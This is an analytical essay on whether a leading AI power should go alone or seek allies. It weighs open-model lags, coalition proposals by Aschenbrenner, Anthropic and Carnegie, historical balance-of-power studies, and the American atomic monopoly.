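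Other tests give longer lags. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests, whose questions are secret, but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to what followers have learned. The seven-month gap between Chinese and American models is an average, and Epoch AI found that the gap had been as long as 14 months.

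These lags are short, given the difference in resources. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, and China about 10 percent. American companies lead by only a few months despite having seven times as much compute. Copying must be a large part of the reason, though Chinese researchers may also be very good at using limited compute well.

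A leader that tried hard to shut others out might do better. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, espionage, the use of American models in research, and distillation. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to curb. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips reached China through Malaysia. If the United States closed these routes, the gap would presumably widen, but nobody knows by how much.

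Raschka's figures also leave out unreleased models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A leader that planned to go alone would release less, so outsiders would find its lead harder to measure just as that lead became more important.

Even if the lag stayed the same, it could matter much more later. If the follower in the worked example copies everything the leader does after seven months, it starts almost level, with a size of 1.9 against the leader's 2. But the leader has 61 percent of the total by year 9 and 87 percent by year 9.9. With a delay of three months, the leader would still have 78 percent by year 9.9. Copying protects the follower only if the delay shrinks as growth speeds up, and there is little sign of this so far. The open-weight models that Raschka examined were roughly two to six months behind at release in both 2024 and 2026.

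These measurements weaken the case for going alone at today's pace of progress, because the United States has not kept even a one-year lead for long. They would reassure other countries much less if AI began to improve itself quickly.

### Aschenbrenner's two circles

Aschenbrenner is very worried about theft but still wants the United States to seek allies. In "IV. The Project", part of *Situational Awareness*, the US government takes control of the leading laboratories by about 2027 or 2028 and forms two groups of countries around them.

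Aschenbrenner proposes that a small inner alliance build superintelligence together, on the model of the Quebec Agreement. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind's researchers, Japan and South Korea would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain, and other NATO members and close democratic allies would add a broader industrial base. They would coordinate on safety and military matters. Aschenbrenner adds that allies would usefully check how the United States used its power. This implies that they would have some say in it, so he treats as a benefit a loss of freedom that a leader could avoid by going alone.

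A much larger group, including countries that are not democracies, would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that nobody would use it to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept restrictions on AI with military uses. This follows the model of Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology, and the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Once it was clearly going to win, the United States would make China a similar offer, with a guarantee not to interfere in Chinese affairs.

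Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead of about two years, so that it could pause for several months to make its systems safe and still be ahead. A two-month lead would leave no time for this. He also wants the largest data centres on American soil, where they would be easier to protect. Allies would therefore supply people, parts and money to a project whose most important equipment was in the United States. Britain was in a similar position in the Second World War, and the United States stopped sharing atomic secrets with it soon after the war.

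*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked the predictions in May 2026. Most of the technology predictions were holding up, but the laboratories had not merged, no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed, and the United States had loosened its export controls. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines have not yet passed.

### Anthropic's case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Its members would secure the supply chain for AI, keep advanced chips from their adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. They would then offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for support, until their adversaries were better off giving up the contest. The proposal is close to Aschenbrenner's plan, but Amodei does not describe a government takeover of the laboratories.

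The physicist Max Tegmark considers the strategy flawed and contrary to American security interests, regardless of its ethics. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control such powerful AI systems, so the winner might lose control of what it built. An article in Current Affairs complains that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. This division is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because American companies want to build data centres in the Gulf monarchies.

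Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies lead by 12 to 24 months, and China's AI companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and win customers in poorer countries because they are cheaper and good enough. Anthropic recommends stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and government support for exporting American AI. It sells American AI and competes with Chinese companies, so it would profit from much of what it recommends.

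The paper argues that a lead and a coalition strengthen each other. The better American AI is, the more countries want it. As they adopt it, American companies earn more and the group that sets the rules for AI grows, which helps the United States stay ahead. Anthropic expects the lead to grow partly because China is short of chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

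The terms for partner countries in Anthropic's paper are mainly commercial. Partners can buy American chips and models, but the paper offers them no guarantee of access and no veto over how the United States uses its own AI. A month after Anthropic published it, the US government blocked foreign use of the company's newest models. A country that had adopted American AI on the paper's advice would have been a customer with few of an ally's rights.

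Selling AI widely also makes it easier to copy. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models, and says that Chinese companies rent banned American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Each new foreign market could add accounts and chips to monitor, so the two parts of the strategy, winning customers abroad and stopping leaks, partly conflict.

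### Carnegie's compute coalition

In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the United States needs allies because it cannot build enough data centres at home. They modelled the value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. One in the United States would be worth roughly $10 billion over its life, and delay would reduce that value more than any other cost they examined.

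| Change | Cost to an American data centre, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 550 |
| Doubling of electricity prices | 441 |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | 338 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |

A typical American data centre takes about 24 months to go from approval to first operation. Before the war with Iran, the United Arab Emirates took about 22 months. Britain takes 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. The United States ranks second to the Emirates in the overall value of a data centre, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

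Such a delay is quite possible. AI data centres around the world will probably need more than 100 gigawatts of power by 2030. By one estimate, the United States added only about 50 gigawatts of steady generating capacity between 2000 and 2023. New power sources there waited five years on average for a grid connection in 2023, and several US states have considered blocking new data centres. The Gulf states could help but not replace everyone else, because together they generate only about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, less than a fifth of the American total. They are also within range of Iranian missiles.

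Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose coalition with no formal organisation. American companies would build more data centres in partner countries, which would get tax revenue, investment and more influence over how companies use AI. The partners would offer quick approvals, electricity, land and money. Members could also speed up reviews of each other's investments, recognise each other's safety tests and cooperate on minerals that China now dominates. The United States could give partners favoured access to chips on negotiated terms, unlike the Biden administration's tiers.

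The figures support this plan better for some allies than for others. Canada, Finland and India could host data centres that the United States had no room for. In Germany and South Korea, a data centre would take longer to build than an American one delayed by a year. Those two countries have more to offer as makers of machinery and memory chips.

Hosting data centres also gives partners power over the leader. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this power to the influence of oil exporters, and think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would let a host do real harm if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline. They mean this as encouragement to potential hosts, but an American president might see it as a reason to keep the data centres at home, as Aschenbrenner recommends.

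| Plan | What the leader would share | With whom | What it would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner alliance | Joint development of superintelligence, and some say over its use | Britain, Japan, South Korea and other close allies | Researchers, chips, industry and money |
| Wider offer | Peaceful benefits, and a promise not to attack | Most other countries | No rival projects, and limits on military uses |
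| Entente | The benefits of AI | Democracies first, then a growing group | Support against its adversaries |
| Sale of American AI | Chips and models, at a price | Most countries outside a group of autocracies | Revenue, and influence over the rules |
| Compute coalition | Data centres, favoured access to chips and joint research | Mainly democracies with something to contribute | Faster construction, and a more secure supply chain |

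### When a leader would want allies

A leader gains more from allies when its rival is close. Suppose allies would add three months to its lead, but sharing secrets with them might cause a leak that wiped out the lead. If the leader is *L* months ahead and the chance of a leak is *p*, sharing gives it an average lead of (1 − *p*)(*L* + 3) months, which is better than going alone if *p* is less than 3/(*L* + 3). A leader three months ahead should accept a risk of up to 50 percent, one eight months ahead up to 27 percent, and one 24 months ahead only about 11 percent. If a coalition gave the United States the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants, the United States would then have less reason to share secrets with its partners.

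The numbers are invented, and a leader might care less about its average lead than about keeping a lead large enough to let it pause for safety. In practice, a leader can reduce the risk of leaks by choosing what to share. Selling access to a model reveals much less than handing over its parameters, so a government that feared leaks could still have many customers, though far fewer research partners.

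A leader also needs allies more when they hold scarce inputs. Superintelligent AI might help the United States replace the chokepoints described earlier by designing new machines and factories. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its government can override local opposition to data centres. It mainly lacks advanced chips, and most of the countries that could supply the equipment to make them are American partners. If China took the lead anyway, it would probably have learned to make those chips itself, and might then need allies less than the United States does now.

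Allies have reason to worry that a leader will stop needing them. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A group of democracies that had outgrown China could split in the same way. Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote the Trump administration's National Security Strategy, which puts the American economy at $30 trillion and those of its allies and partners at another $35 trillion. At those sizes the United States would be slightly less than half of the bloc, so it could not outgrow partners that kept trading with each other unless AI first raised its share above half. Davidson thinks a common commitment to democracy might hold the group together.

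Domestic politics gives the United States reasons both to seek allies and to go alone. Opposition to new data centres is a reason to build abroad, and AI companies that want foreign customers will lobby against a policy of keeping everything at home. Voters may dislike a policy that makes them poorer in order to keep other democracies behind. But politicians can win support by promising to keep jobs and technology in the country, and a government that distrusts its allies may care little about what they could contribute. To go completely alone, the government would have to control American companies far more tightly than it does today, year after year, while they gave up most of their foreign sales.

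## Does history show coalitions forming against the strongest state?

A state that leads in AI would risk more by going alone if other states would unite against it. Coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. But Rome conquered nearly everyone around it, and no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War. Because there are famous examples of both outcomes, several scholars have tried to test systematically whether states tend to unite against the strongest one.

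### Five centuries of armies and navies

Levy and Thompson's test covers the longest period, from 1495 to 1999. In *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe* (2005), they compared the European great powers by the size of their armies and looked for alliances of other great powers against the leader. Such alliances were common when the leader had roughly a third or more of the great powers' combined strength, but not when it had less. Among five great powers, a leader with a third of the total is twice as strong as the average rival, which has a sixth. A state that is only slightly ahead doesn't seem to provoke a coalition.

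Levy and Thompson later ran a similar test on the leading sea power. This time they measured strength by each state's share of the warships best suited to fighting on the open ocean, such as ships of the line in the eighteenth century and aircraft carriers in the twentieth. Alliances against the leader were much rarer than on land. They also became fewer and smaller as naval power became more concentrated, which is the opposite of what a simple balance-of-power theory predicts.

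Levy and Thompson explain the difference by arguing that governments may resent a sea power's control of markets, but fear invasion far more. A large army can seize territory, remove a country's leaders and impose a new political system. A navy can rarely do any of this to another great power. Sea powers also have less reason to try, because they build navies mainly to protect and expand trade. In 1915 the British writer Norman Angell argued that the world feared German militarism more than British "marinism" because only militarism encroached on social and political freedom. Britain was at war with Germany when he wrote this, but many neutral governments would have agreed.

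Great powers have joined the leading sea power for protection from a nearby enemy, to benefit from its trading system, or to share in the spoils of a war they expected it to win. *By Land or by Sea* (2025) argues that the industrial revolution gave sea powers a further advantage, because it made industry and trade a much easier route to power than war. Coastal areas now create roughly two-thirds of the world's wealth, so most countries gain when somebody keeps the sea lanes open.

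The findings about land and sea are not independent of each other. A few well-known cases show why:

| Event | Response to the leading land power | Response to the leading sea power |
|---|---|---|
| Austria joins Britain and Russia against Napoleon, 1805 | Opposed France | Joined Britain |
| Britain and France sign the NATO treaty, 1949 | Opposed the Soviet Union | Joined the United States |
| Prussia stays out of the wars with France, 1795–1806 | Neutral | Neutral |
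| Spain joins France in its war with Britain, 1779 | No coalition against it | Opposed Britain |

The alliances of 1805 and 1949 support both findings, because the states that opposed the strongest army turned to the strongest navy for help. Much of the sea power's popularity may therefore come from fear of a land power. In that case, the United States would attract fewer partners in AI if China and Russia looked less dangerous, however good American models were.

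Coalitions against the leading sea power do sometimes form, as when Spain joined the war against Britain in 1779. Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, points out that Britain faced France, Spain and the Netherlands together during the War of American Independence, although none of them could have seriously threatened it alone. Britain lost thirteen colonies in that war. But its enemies were mostly taking advantage of a rebellion that had already tied down its army, rather than acting out of fear of its growing strength.

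### Blagden's objections

In a 2011 exchange with Levy and Thompson in the journal International Security, David Blagden objected that geography might explain their result. Britain is an island, and oceans separate the United States from the other great powers. Other states may have left them alone because water makes invasion difficult, not because sea powers behave differently. If other states felt safe because of the water, an AI leader that can do harm from across an ocean will not reassure them. But a leader that sells its AI widely might still reassure them if they felt safe because the leading sea power mainly wanted to trade.

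The Netherlands helps to distinguish between these explanations, though not conclusively. It was the leading sea power for much of the seventeenth century without being an island, and in 1672 France, England and two small German states attacked it together, which gives Blagden some support. However, England was the main naval rival of the Dutch, and Levy and Thompson expect sea powers to threaten each other more than they threaten land powers. France was hardly trying to contain a stronger neighbour, since Louis XIV had by far the larger army and wanted territory.

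Blagden also objects that Levy and Thompson count alliances but leave out arms build-ups. For example, Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898, with Britain as the obvious target. This was internal balancing against the leading sea power.

Levy and Thompson defended their conclusions in the same exchange, and the German case does not contradict their narrower claim that coalitions rarely form against the leading naval power. Britain responded to the German fleet by building more ships and settling its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, so Germany's effort to catch up left Britain with more friendly powers than before. Still, Blagden's point limits what anyone can conclude about AI from a lack of alliances against the United States, because China's spending on chip factories and data centres is also a form of resistance.

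Cost may explain why naval challengers have tended to build up their own fleets rather than form alliances. *Sea Power*, which tests a formal model on more than two dozen navies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, finds that naval strength is more concentrated than land strength. Warships require a lot of capital, and a state has to pay for shipyards and designs before it has a single ship. The model also accounts for periodic bursts of naval arms competition. Frontier AI has similarly high starting costs, so one or two rich challengers may race to catch up while smaller states contribute almost nothing.

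### Eight older systems

Levy and Thompson studied Europe and the global system that grew out of it. In another paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), they warned that the patterns in both systems probably do not apply to others. Wohlforth, Little and seven colleagues tested this on other systems in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007), which summarises eight case studies that together cover more than 2,000 years. The cases include the Assyrian empire, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the Warring States of ancient China, the Americas before and after the arrival of Europeans, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

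In the companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and examine how much of each system the strongest state controlled. They count an alliance as balancing only if it aimed to check a state that might come to dominate the whole system. They also look for internal balancing, including attempts to copy the leading state's weapons and institutions.

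The usual outcome was hegemony. Outcomes alone would therefore have refuted the theory, so Kaufman and colleagues also checked whether states had tried to balance against the strongest state before they lost. They sometimes had, but seldom well enough. When Persia invaded Greece in 480 BCE, only about 30 of the several hundred Greek cities fought it together, though they won. In China, the last joint attack on Qin, the strongest state, failed in 241 BCE, and twenty years later Qin had conquered all the others.

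Several obstacles to opposing the strongest state recur in history. States left the work to others, and they were often unsure which rising power was the real danger. A rising state could also buy off its opponents one at a time, as Qin did. Copying the strongest state's methods could require a ruler to reorganise the army and taxes at the expense of the nobles who kept that ruler in power. A modern government that wants to catch up in AI may likewise have to override companies, unions or ministries that prefer things as they are.

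The Roman case gives states the most reason to doubt that a leader's distance will protect them. In about 201 BCE several Greek states feared Macedonia, the nearest great power, and asked Rome for help. Rome was stronger but lay across the Adriatic Sea, and its armies had gone home after earlier wars in the region. Rome defeated Macedonia, and within about sixty years it ruled Greece. Each Greek state had responded reasonably to its most urgent threat. Kaufman and colleagues treat this as a general danger, because states that join a distant power against a nearer one may remove the only rival that could have stopped the distant power.

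Wohlforth and colleagues conclude that a rising state tended to achieve hegemony if it could absorb and govern the places it conquered, and if no new great power entered the system from outside. They consider these the most important factors and find that the usual balance-of-power theories omit them. Assyria dominated the Middle East for more than a century until the Medes, a people from its edges, joined Babylon in destroying it. Modern Europe escaped hegemony partly because Russia and later the United States entered its wars.

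Neither condition is encouraging for states that want to stop an AI leader. The international system today covers the whole world, so no outside power can enter it, although a fast-growing country such as India might play a similar role. One of the main limits on how far past empires could grow was the need to find enough loyal officials, tax collectors and police to govern people who did not want them. AI could remove that limit by doing much of the work of governing.

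These cases are limited evidence because most of them concern farming societies, where a ruler grew richer by taking land. Conquest is a much less reliable way to gain wealth today. Hegemony also didn't always bring conquest. Kang's chapter on East Asia describes long periods when Korea and Vietnam accepted China's higher rank but largely ran their own affairs. That history gives some reason to doubt that China's neighbours would unite against a Chinese lead in AI, although nationalism is much stronger now.

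### How the definition changes the count

Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) found that threatened states mostly ally against the state threatening them, which seems to suggest that coalitions do form against the strongest state. Walt examined Middle Eastern diplomacy from 1955 to 1979 and identified 36 alliances, which involved 86 decisions by individual states. The few states that sided with the threatening state were mostly weak or short of allies.

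But most of these governments were reacting to a neighbour rather than to the strongest state in the world. Saudi Arabia relied on the United States in the 1960s largely because it feared Egypt. Walt counts this as balancing, since Egypt was the threat. Kaufman and colleagues would count it as joining a potential hegemon, because the Saudis did nothing to check American power and may have added to it. A leading state can therefore learn something from Walt's count about how to win partners, but very little about whether other states would stop it.

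The historian Paul Schroeder argued in "Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory" (1994) that from 1648 to 1945 threatened European states often did something other than balance against the stronger side. Some hid by declaring neutrality or hoping the danger would pass, as Prussia did from 1795 to 1806. Others tried to remove the source of conflict through shared rules, which Schroeder calls transcending. Many, especially small states, joined the stronger side. Even in the wars against Napoleon, often cited as an example of balancing, Austria, Prussia, Russia and Spain each spent years as France's ally.

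Schroeder uses historical episodes, not a systematic count, so his evidence can't show exactly how common each response was. Defenders of balance-of-power theory can also reply that a grand coalition did defeat Napoleon, though only in 1814, more than twenty years after the wars began.

Frendem offers a good explanation of why great powers join a state that might come to dominate them. A government that opposes the potential hegemon uses money and soldiers that it needs against its neighbours, who may ally with the hegemon to attack it. Neighbours can be just as deadly as a potential hegemon. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided up all of Poland between 1772 and 1795, although none of them was close to dominating Europe. Frendem tests the theory on European great powers from 1683 to 1913 and finds that their choices closely matched the relative danger from the hegemon and from their neighbours.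 The theory also predicts mixed strategies when both dangers are high.

By this logic, an Indian government might help the United States extend its AI lead even if it believed the lead would eventually threaten India. Opposing the United States would leave India weaker against China and Pakistan in the meantime. The choice would be rational for India, even though the result could be bad for every state that made it.

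Some scholars have scaled back balance-of-power theory considerably because of the accumulated exceptions. Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, thinks realists might rescue a "weak" version of it but would probably do better with a broader account of how states compete for power.

### The coalition that did not form after 1991

Balance-of-power theory had its clearest modern test after the Soviet Union collapsed. Waltz wrote in 1993 that hegemony leads to balance and had done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". He expected new great powers, most likely Germany, Japan and China, to emerge and check the United States.

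At least twice, a coalition against the United States seemed possible but did not form. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without UN Security Council approval, and commentators talked of a Russian and Chinese alliance. In 2003 France and Germany led European opposition to the American invasion of Iraq. Simms notes that Russia and China reached no formal agreement, and that the European effort produced only a widely mocked "chocolate summit" of France, Germany and a few others. European governments even spent less on defence than they had during the Cold War.

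Robert Pape and T. V. Paul argued in separate articles in 2005 that states were engaged in "soft balancing", which means using diplomacy, economic policy and international institutions to delay or frustrate a leading state without confronting its armed forces. Pape's examples include Turkey's refusal in 2003 to let American ground troops invade Iraq from its territory. Paul pointed to efforts by France, Germany and Russia to deny the invasion UN approval. Pape warned that such cooperation could later turn into a military coalition.

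Brooks and Wohlforth replied the same year in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*. They examined Russia's help for Iran's nuclear programme, the partnership between Russia and China, European defence cooperation and the opposition to the Iraq war. In each case they found that ordinary motives better explained what governments had done. Russia's nuclear industry needed customers, for example, and German voters opposed the war. Brooks and Wohlforth argued that an action is not balancing if the state would have taken it even with no wish to check American power.

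Their standard seems right, including for AI. When a European government pays for a data centre, it may want to limit American influence, but it may also want to create jobs, speed up public services or subsidise a national company. It is balancing in their sense only if it would not have built the centre without the American lead. If a government pays extra or accepts a worse model to avoid American suppliers, that is much stronger evidence that it wants to limit American influence.

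States can still create obstacles for the leader without intending to balance against it. Voeten, in the journal issue that Simms introduces, notes that European governments created the International Criminal Court although the United States did not join. Asian governments set up their own emergency lending scheme, the Chiang Mai Initiative, after the financial crisis of the late 1990s. Institutions and military capabilities can outlast the purposes governments create them for. For example, European AI that began as industrial policy could later give Europe the means to refuse an American demand.

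### Why the absence is hard to interpret

Scholars offer several explanations for why no coalition formed against the United States. According to Layne, defenders of American predominance say that the United States was too strong for other states to balance against and too benevolent to give them a reason to try. Walt would add that most states feared a neighbour more than they feared the United States. Levy and Thompson see no puzzle, because the United States is a sea power and states have seldom formed coalitions against leading sea powers.

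All of these were true, to some degree, of the United States in the 1990s, so the absence of a coalition cannot show which mattered most. A future AI leader might have only some of these advantages. China, for instance, would have many worried neighbours and no ocean separating it from most of them. A more aggressive United States would still be strong and distant but no longer look benevolent. The years after 1991 are weak evidence about how states would respond if either country led in AI.

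China's later rise has revived the argument that Waltz was right about balancing but expected it too soon. China appears to be engaged in internal balancing, which means building up its own strength rather than forming alliances. Much of its military build-up followed the Taiwan crisis of 1996, when the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards the island. China now has more warships than the United States, although American ships are larger on average. Its spending on AI and chips is partly a response to American export controls.

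But China's economic growth, which paid for the build-up, had other causes. Voeten points out that this growth depended on access to world markets, which the United States helped to provide, partly because it worried less about the long-term effects of China's growth after the Cold War. China wanted to become rich whether or not one state dominated the world. A country of more than a billion people that grew quickly was bound to become more powerful, so Waltz's theory is not needed to explain China's rise.

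No coalition has formed around China either. China and Russia declared a partnership without limits in February 2022, but no treaty obliges either to defend the other. Many of China's neighbours have instead moved closer to the United States. Australia, for example, agreed in 2021 to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. The best case for Waltz is that one very large state, China, eventually built up its own strength, about two decades after the Soviet collapse. A response that slow would come too late against an AI leader whose lead was growing quickly.

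### Is a lead in AI more like an army or a navy?

Since coalitions have formed far more often against dominant armies than against dominant navies, it matters which of the two AI resembles.

| | Dominant army | Dominant navy | Lead in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it can reach | Mainly neighbours | Coasts and trade routes worldwide | Any country with computer networks |
| Whether it can replace a foreign government | Yes | Rarely, if the other state is strong | Not by itself today, but much stronger AI might |
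| What others gain from it | Protection for its allies | Safe trade, and protection for its allies | Useful models, and better defences for its allies |
| How soon it could threaten a partner | Weeks or months, often with visible preparations | Weeks, usually with visible preparations | Possibly hours, with little warning |

For now, AI looks more like sea power than land power. American companies sell their models for profit, and foreign customers such as a Spanish hospital benefit from using them. Selling them doesn't require occupying anyone's territory. China, the other serious contender, has the most to fear, much as leading sea powers have most alarmed their naval rivals. If the resemblance holds, a larger American lead should attract more partners, and the main resistance should be Chinese spending on chips and data centres.

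This would not make an AI leader harmless, because sea powers have been restrained mainly towards other strong states. Levy and Thompson limit their claim to great powers in the more developed parts of the world. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, the British navy forced China to open its ports and give up Hong Kong. A middle power that depends on foreign AI may be more like China in 1839 than like France, which Britain had to treat with more care.

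Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) also find that states with more naval power are more likely to start disputes. Navies let governments intervene in distant places where they have little at stake, and make it easier to reconsider commitments that no longer seem worth the risk. Access to AI over the internet has both properties to an extreme degree. A state that leads in AI could put pressure on a faraway country without sending anyone there, and drop that country as soon as helping it became inconvenient.

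AI would resemble land power if a state could use it to threaten other governments inside their own borders, as it could with an army. Cyberattacks can already destroy a country's resources from abroad. More capable systems might help a faction seize power or manipulate an election. Large numbers of AI-directed drones and robots could occupy territory, although they would still have to cross the border. A state with such means would be dangerous to every other government, including its partners.

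In that case the European record suggests that a coalition would form once the leader was strong enough. The threshold for armies was about a third, but it may not apply to AI, because computing power that runs chatbots doesn't threaten any state's independence. If it did apply, the United States would be far past it, with about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power. Few states have combined against the United States, which suggests that most governments still see its AI as a useful service.

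Even if they are right today, they could be wrong within a few years, because AI can change from one kind of power to the other more easily than ships can. Britain could not have turned its fleet into an army big enough to occupy France. Raising one would have taken years, and France would have seen it happening. An AI leader could use the same data centres to serve foreign customers one month and attack their networks the next. Its partners would have joined when it looked like a distant trading power, much as the Greek states turned to Rome. They should therefore watch closely what the leader builds around its AI, especially large robot forces, which would be harder to hide than a new use for an existing model.

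## What the American nuclear monopoly did to allies and rivals

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is the closest historical case of one state alone holding a technology that might decide wars. It lasted from the first American test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. During those four years, the United States had to decide what it owed Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

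### The wartime partnership

In 1940 the British atomic project was larger and more advanced than the American one. The United States offered to combine the two in August 1941, but British officials didn't reply. Within a year the American project had overtaken theirs, and by waiting Britain had lost its best chance to bargain. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Winston Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset" and that the country would soon have little to contribute to a merger.

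Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt merged their countries' atomic bomb projects in August 1943, on terms that favoured the United States. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gave each country a veto over the other's use of the bomb and barred both from telling anyone else about it without consent. Scientists working on the same problems would share their results fully, but a joint committee would decide case by case what Britain could learn about designing and running the large plants it would need to make its own bombs. The President would decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war.

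In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a memorandum promising full collaboration on military and commercial uses of atomic energy after Japan's defeat, unless both governments agreed to stop. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials could not find his copy, so Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for theirs. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the memorandum, which a trusted officer had flown out, with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, still questioned whether the document was genuine. Years later the American copy turned up among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because someone had assumed that "Tube Alloys", the code name for the project, concerned naval guns.

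Harry Truman, Roosevelt's successor, made his own promise in November 1945, when he signed a statement with the British and Canadian prime ministers that called for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department official Arneson, describes how quickly the governments disagreed about what those words meant. Britain wanted help with reactors that would produce plutonium for bombs. Truman replied in April 1946 that he had meant only basic scientific information. American officials thought Britain was too exposed to attack to be a good site for such reactors. They also worried that they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, where it might disrupt talks on international control.

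### What Congress did and did not know

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned Truman's refusal into law. Senator Brien McMahon had introduced it as a fairly liberal bill that would take atomic energy out of military control. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Groves opposed it partly because he thought its security provisions were weak. In February 1946, news broke that a Soviet official who had defected in Canada had exposed a spy ring, which included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the atomic project.

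Congress rewrote the section on information in the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The final Act made all information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it was created, and barred the United States from sharing it with any ally. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written a few days earlier.

Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt had signed without consulting them. It is doubtful that knowing about it would have stopped them from passing the McMahon Act, though McMahon told Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." Truman had refused to help with the reactors before either house voted. When Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper learned of the agreement in 1947, they were appalled that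 Britain had a veto over American bombs and pressed the administration to get rid of it. If Congress had known in 1946, it might have made an exception for Britain, but it might also have cancelled the agreement openly.

### The Soviet Union builds a bomb

The Soviet Union responded to the monopoly mainly by building its own bomb. Stalin had started a small atomic project during the war, and two weeks after Hiroshima he made it a top priority. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at the American weapons laboratory, had already given Soviet intelligence the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and Soviet engineers copied it closely. American intelligence had expected the first Soviet test most likely in 1953, so the test in 1949 came as a shock.

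The 1946 Act could do little about leaks because the worst had already happened. It probably delayed Britain more than it delayed the Soviet Union. Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, although it spent far less on the work.

The bomb did not make the Soviet Union easier to negotiate with, as American leaders had hoped it would. When the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, Vyacheslav Molotov joked about the American bomb and conceded nothing. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look intimidated.

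Stalin also tightened his control of Eastern Europe. In 1947 he kept its governments out of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme, and in February 1948 local communists seized power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing. The American bomb was at most one reason for this. Germany had invaded Russia twice in thirty years, and Stalin would probably have wanted obedient neighbours anyway. Control of the region also helped him end the monopoly, since much of the early Soviet uranium came from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

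International control might have prevented a race. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all atomic work that could lead to weapons. No country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs, while the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check for a secret Soviet project. In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without them.

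### Britain builds its own bomb and joins NATO

Britain responded by making itself less dependent on the United States while trying to keep the Americans close. In October 1946 Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, the finance and trade ministers, argued that the country could not afford a uranium plant costing £30–40 million. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, overruled them. He wanted a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it", and he didn't want any later foreign secretary to be talked to as the US Secretary of State had just talked to him. On 8 January 1947 Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers secretly authorised work on a British bomb. The British Academy notes that the group did not include Dalton and Cripps.

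Attlee worried mainly that the United States might withdraw from Europe, as it had after the First World War, and NATO was still more than two years away. *What's the Context?* (2022), on the British government's history blog, quotes the historian Margaret Gowing, who concluded that Britain could be sure of an atomic deterrent only if it made one itself. American officials knew that Britain was the country most likely to build a bomb next, and did not think it was in their interest to help.

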